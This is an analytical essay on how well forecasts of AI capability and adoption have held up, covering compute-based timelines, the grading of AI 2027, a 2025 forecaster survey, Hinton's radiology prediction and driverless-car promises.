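If AI capabilities advance quickly but adoption is slow, institutions could have the least warning relative to the size of the change. Employment and GDP figures would look normal while AI companies automated their research, and the best evidence of this would be confidential, as it was in METR's report. Governments that waited for economic statistics to change would have plenty of time to deal with lost jobs but might be too late to set rules for automated AI research.

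| Capability | Adoption | Capability takeoff | Economic growth | Time for institutions to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | Begins inside AI companies, and rising revenue pays for more chips | Could rise far above past rates within a few years, unless physical work and other weak links limit it | Very little; job losses, misuse and control of AI become urgent together |
| Fast | Slow | Can still begin, mostly on chips that companies already have or have ordered | Stays near its old rate at first, then rises as firms catch up, perhaps suddenly if AI does the reorganising | Years or decades for jobs and most industries, but perhaps only months for misuse and control of AI |
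| Slow | Fast | None soon; revenue pays for steady improvement | Rises for a time as firms learn to use the AI they have, then depends on further gains in capability | Several years to adapt to changes in work, with evidence from wide use; longer to prepare for a takeoff |
| Slow | Slow | Moves even further away, because weak revenue reduces spending on chips | Rises little for many years | Decades for most changes, though a collapse in AI investment could need a quick response |

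## How earlier forecasts turned out

Few of the well-known forecasts of AI capability have reached the dates they were made for, and hardly anyone who forecast AI use gave a date. Some forecasters misjudged what AI would be able to do, while others judged that fairly well but were wrong about how people would use it.

### Dates based on computing power

The forecasters who used the brain as a yardstick were estimating when AI would roughly match people, though they defined this in different ways.

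| Forecaster | Made in | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | Missed |
| Moravec | 1999 | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil and Legg | About 2000 | Late 2020s | Not yet due |
| Cotra (Bio Anchors) | 2020 | 2050 (median) | Not yet due; some inputs were too cautious |
| Davidson | 2023 | 2040 | Not yet due; newer inputs give the late 2020s or early 2030s |

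Moravec's error in 1988 was mainly about software. The fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2008, about the speed Bio Anchors assumes for a brain, but nobody had software that could make it do what a brain does. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates look accurate when compared with the AI Futures Project's current ones, but they could still be wrong, and people tend to remember the old predictions that now look good.

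Cotra's forecast was close on chip prices and company spending but far too low on algorithmic progress, according to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027*. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by 14 and the second by 59,000. Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of one old image-recognition task, on which researchers had already found most of the easy improvements. Progress was faster on the harder tasks at the frontier. Cotra had named algorithmic progress as the least certain input.

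### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made many dated, numerical predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 by calculating how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario. A score of 1 means the measure moved at the predicted pace, and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. For example, in the scenario a leading AI company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, after six months, so on a simple calculation its valuation grew at a third of the predicted pace.

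| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Growth on a central path from the forecasters' April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Lead of the top American AI company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

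The time-horizon result depends on which prediction is graded. The graph the forecasters originally shared contained an error, and actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as its curve predicted.

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the scores within each category and then across categories, which put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. A simple average of the 15 predictions' scores gives 75%, and the median is 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. By August, with more data, the forecasters put the pace at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. The choice of average therefore changes the estimate about as much as the new data did.

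The forecast for uplift also scored badly, mainly because METR's experiment with open-source developers led the forecasters to lower their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of the year was about what they had originally assumed for the start. The AI Futures Project has since acknowledged that the grade is arguably too harsh, because uplift grew over the year and nobody has measured it well.

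The scenario had AI advance from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, or between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which is late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. The calculation assumes the events will happen in the predicted order, only later. The 2025 predictions are a weak test of this assumption because AI was not yet doing most of the research. By November 2026, the evidence from Anthropic had surprised the forecasters because it suggested faster progress.

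The scenario did worse on politics and public opinion. The forecasters' largest error by August was in how much public attention AI would receive. The scenario also predicted that China would consolidate its AI companies' work by mid-2026, but there was no sign of this. It did correctly predict that assistants able to operate a computer would appear in 2025 and struggle to attract many users.

Kokotajlo's earlier essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, shows a similar pattern. Writing in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he foresaw training runs costing over $100 million and models that reason through intermediate steps. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet along ideological lines by 2026, which has not happened on the scale he described. But he also made a correct political prediction, that the United States would broadly restrict exports of AI chips.

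### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed people on their predictions for AI's test scores and real-world effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median predictions with the results at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
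| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were mostly close on benchmarks. They were much less accurate on revenue, which they underestimated by almost half, and on public concern, which they overestimated threefold. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even a forecast that tripled it would have been $19.2 billion, which was still too low.

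AI enthusiasts can underestimate demand. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet they underestimated what customers would pay within a year.

Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well overall as those who expected them later. Epoch AI notes that people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will replace human workers, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Predicting benchmarks well is therefore weak evidence for either group's timelines.

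### Radiologists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, says Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would take over image-based diagnosis, but not to give advice about employment.

The advice was wrong. The number of radiologists enrolled in Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). Radiologists' average pay was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, adopted more than 250 AI models and still had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect's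 *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). Much of the national growth only kept up with the population, however. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that the number of radiologists rose 12% from 2010 to 2022, while the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5.

The prediction about capability was partly right. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 model, CheXNet, that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models perform a single task on one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Their accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data they were not trained on.

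Regulation and insurance were the next obstacles. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. American regulators demand much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, and a developer that retrains an approved model must get it approved again. Some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed.

Demand for scans also grew. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI had made scans cheaper and quicker to produce. But this growth alone would not have protected their jobs if AI had taken over the reading. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that and other work grew in line with the number of scans, hospitals would need

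1.25 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.80

times as many radiologists as before, a fall of 20%. The fall would be larger for the many radiologists who now work remotely and do little except read scans. Employment therefore held up mainly because AI did not take over the reading, first because it was not good enough and then increasingly because rules and insurance stood in the way.

People disagree about how much the rules now matter. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, believes AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* replies that AI is not ready to do so on any meaningful scale. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton has accepted that he focused too narrowly on images and expected change too soon, but maintains that he was right about the direction.

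Radiologists often spend five or six years in specialist training. If hospitals had acted on the 2016 forecast and stopped taking trainees that year, few new radiologists would have qualified from about 2021, while caseloads were still rising.

Gans finds it reassuring for other workers that radiologists still have jobs, because radiology seemed unusually easy to automate. This is less reassuring for occupations such as programming, where no law requires a licensed person to approve the work.

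Wide use of a tool need not bring a benefit, so an accurate adoption forecast can still be a poor guide to the tool's value. In 1998, regulators approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But in a study of 43 clinics, the seven that used such software carried out 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

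### Driverless cars

Car and technology executives made bolder promises than Hinton's, and about their own products. In September 2016, Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer wrote that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years (quoted in Pushing Pixels, *Hindsight 2021*, 2021). In February 2019, Elon Musk promised that by the end of that year a Tesla would be able to drive its owner from a parking space to any destination without help (The Next Web, 2019).

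In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) tracks 20 such predictions from around 2017, mostly by executives. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. On 1 January 2018, Brooks also published his own predictions, many of which were that something would not happen before a given year.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars by 2021 (Zimmer) | 2016 | Missed |
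| Teslas drive door to door without help in 2019 (Musk) | 2019 | Missed |
| No driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a large US city before 2032 (Brooks) | 2018 | Waymo offered something close in San Francisco by 2024, with remote human help |
| No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028 (Brooks) | 2018 | Very likely to prove right |
| A million Waymo rides a week by the end of 2026 (Waymo) | 2025 | Just over half a million in November 2026 |

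The last forecast comes from Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025). Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, is far ahead of its American competitors. It operated in 13 areas in November, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It would have had to nearly double its weekly rides in the last six weeks of the year to meet its target.

Limited capability caused most of the delay to driverless cars in the early years. The promised cars did not exist, and in May 2020 a New York Times article, relayed in Slashdot's *This Was Supposed to Be the Year Driverless Cars Went Mainstream*, described the technology as "still far from ready". Uber sold its self-driving unit that December.

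Since then it has become harder to separate capability from regulation. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. The ban was regulatory, but the state imposed it because the cars had failed to handle unusual situations. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in other states too. *Free Waymo rides in California?* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes a more clearly regulatory delay. In July a state agency's late decision was keeping Waymo out of parts of California and preventing it from charging for rides in its newest vehicle.

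Waymo calculates that, over 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software changes too often for data from past miles to establish how safe it is now. Reimer also thinks driverless cars will have to be far safer than people before the public accepts them widely. If he is right, a forecaster who expects adoption as soon as AI matches a human driver will be years too early.

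There is little sign that a lack of passengers has held Waymo back. Its rides more than tripled in 2025, and Brooks usually had to wait longer for a Waymo than for an Uber. A shortage of support staff may be a bigger constraint. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do at some of the unlit traffic signals. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. A plan based on the number of driverless cars would have underestimated how many people the service still needed.

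### Forecasts of adoption

Most forecasts of AI use that can now be checked covered two years or less, and some were too high and others too low. American firms at first overestimated their own AI use six months ahead, then later underestimated it. Only the slower version of Epoch AI's curve for Ramp's customers fits the data. AI companies' revenue exceeded the December 2025 trend, but OpenAI's revenue fell short of the company's target.

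Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on productivity are mostly too recent to score. Acemoglu's estimate covers roughly the ten years to 2034, and the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed were forecasting three years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the date of a capability milestone rather than an adoption milestone, and Paul David gave no date when he compared computers with the dynamo.

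Brooks has one of the few long records of dated predictions about deployment and use. He argues that research, hype, deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming otherwise. In 2018, some readers thought his prediction that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027 was far too pessimistic. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* reports that electric cars made up less than 8.5% of sales in 2025. Brooks also predicted that robots able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would not arrive before 2028. He still sees no reliable demonstration of even one such task.

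These predictions are easier to get right because of their form. A prediction that something will not happen before 2028 is correct if it happens in 2028, later or never, so it can be wrong only by being too pessimistic. Brooks made his largest error this way, when Waymo's service appeared eight years before his date. He does not fully count it as an error because he meant cars that drive with no human help. That is a fair reading of what companies promised in 2018, but the service already offers passengers a taxi without a driver.

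### Why the two records are hard to compare

Capability-side forecasters have usually predicted test scores, computing power or a date for human-level AI, while demand-side forecasters have predicted the share of firms using a tool or the growth of output. An error of ten percentage points on a programming test cannot be converted into an error in the number of firms using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades, so there may be no clear test of their forecast until the 2040s, whereas a forecast that names 2027 can be proved wrong in 2028.

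Simple tallies also count some errors many times. The executives' 18 missed dates for driverless cars share one mistaken belief about how soon a car could handle rare situations on the road. The executives had products to sell and investors to impress, so their record is weak evidence of how well a disinterested forecaster would have done. Academics and commentators choose what to publish too, and few of them return to grade it. The AI Futures Project and Brooks deserve credit for doing so, but both grade their own work and have had to decide what ambiguous predictions meant.

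In a better comparison, the same people would forecast both capability and use at the same time, with the same deadline and an outside judge. The AI Digest survey comes closest, but its results favour neither kind of model, because the median respondent predicted benchmarks well, underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. The survey also covered only one year, and most respondents already followed AI closely. A second edition covers 2026, and its questions resolve at the end of December.
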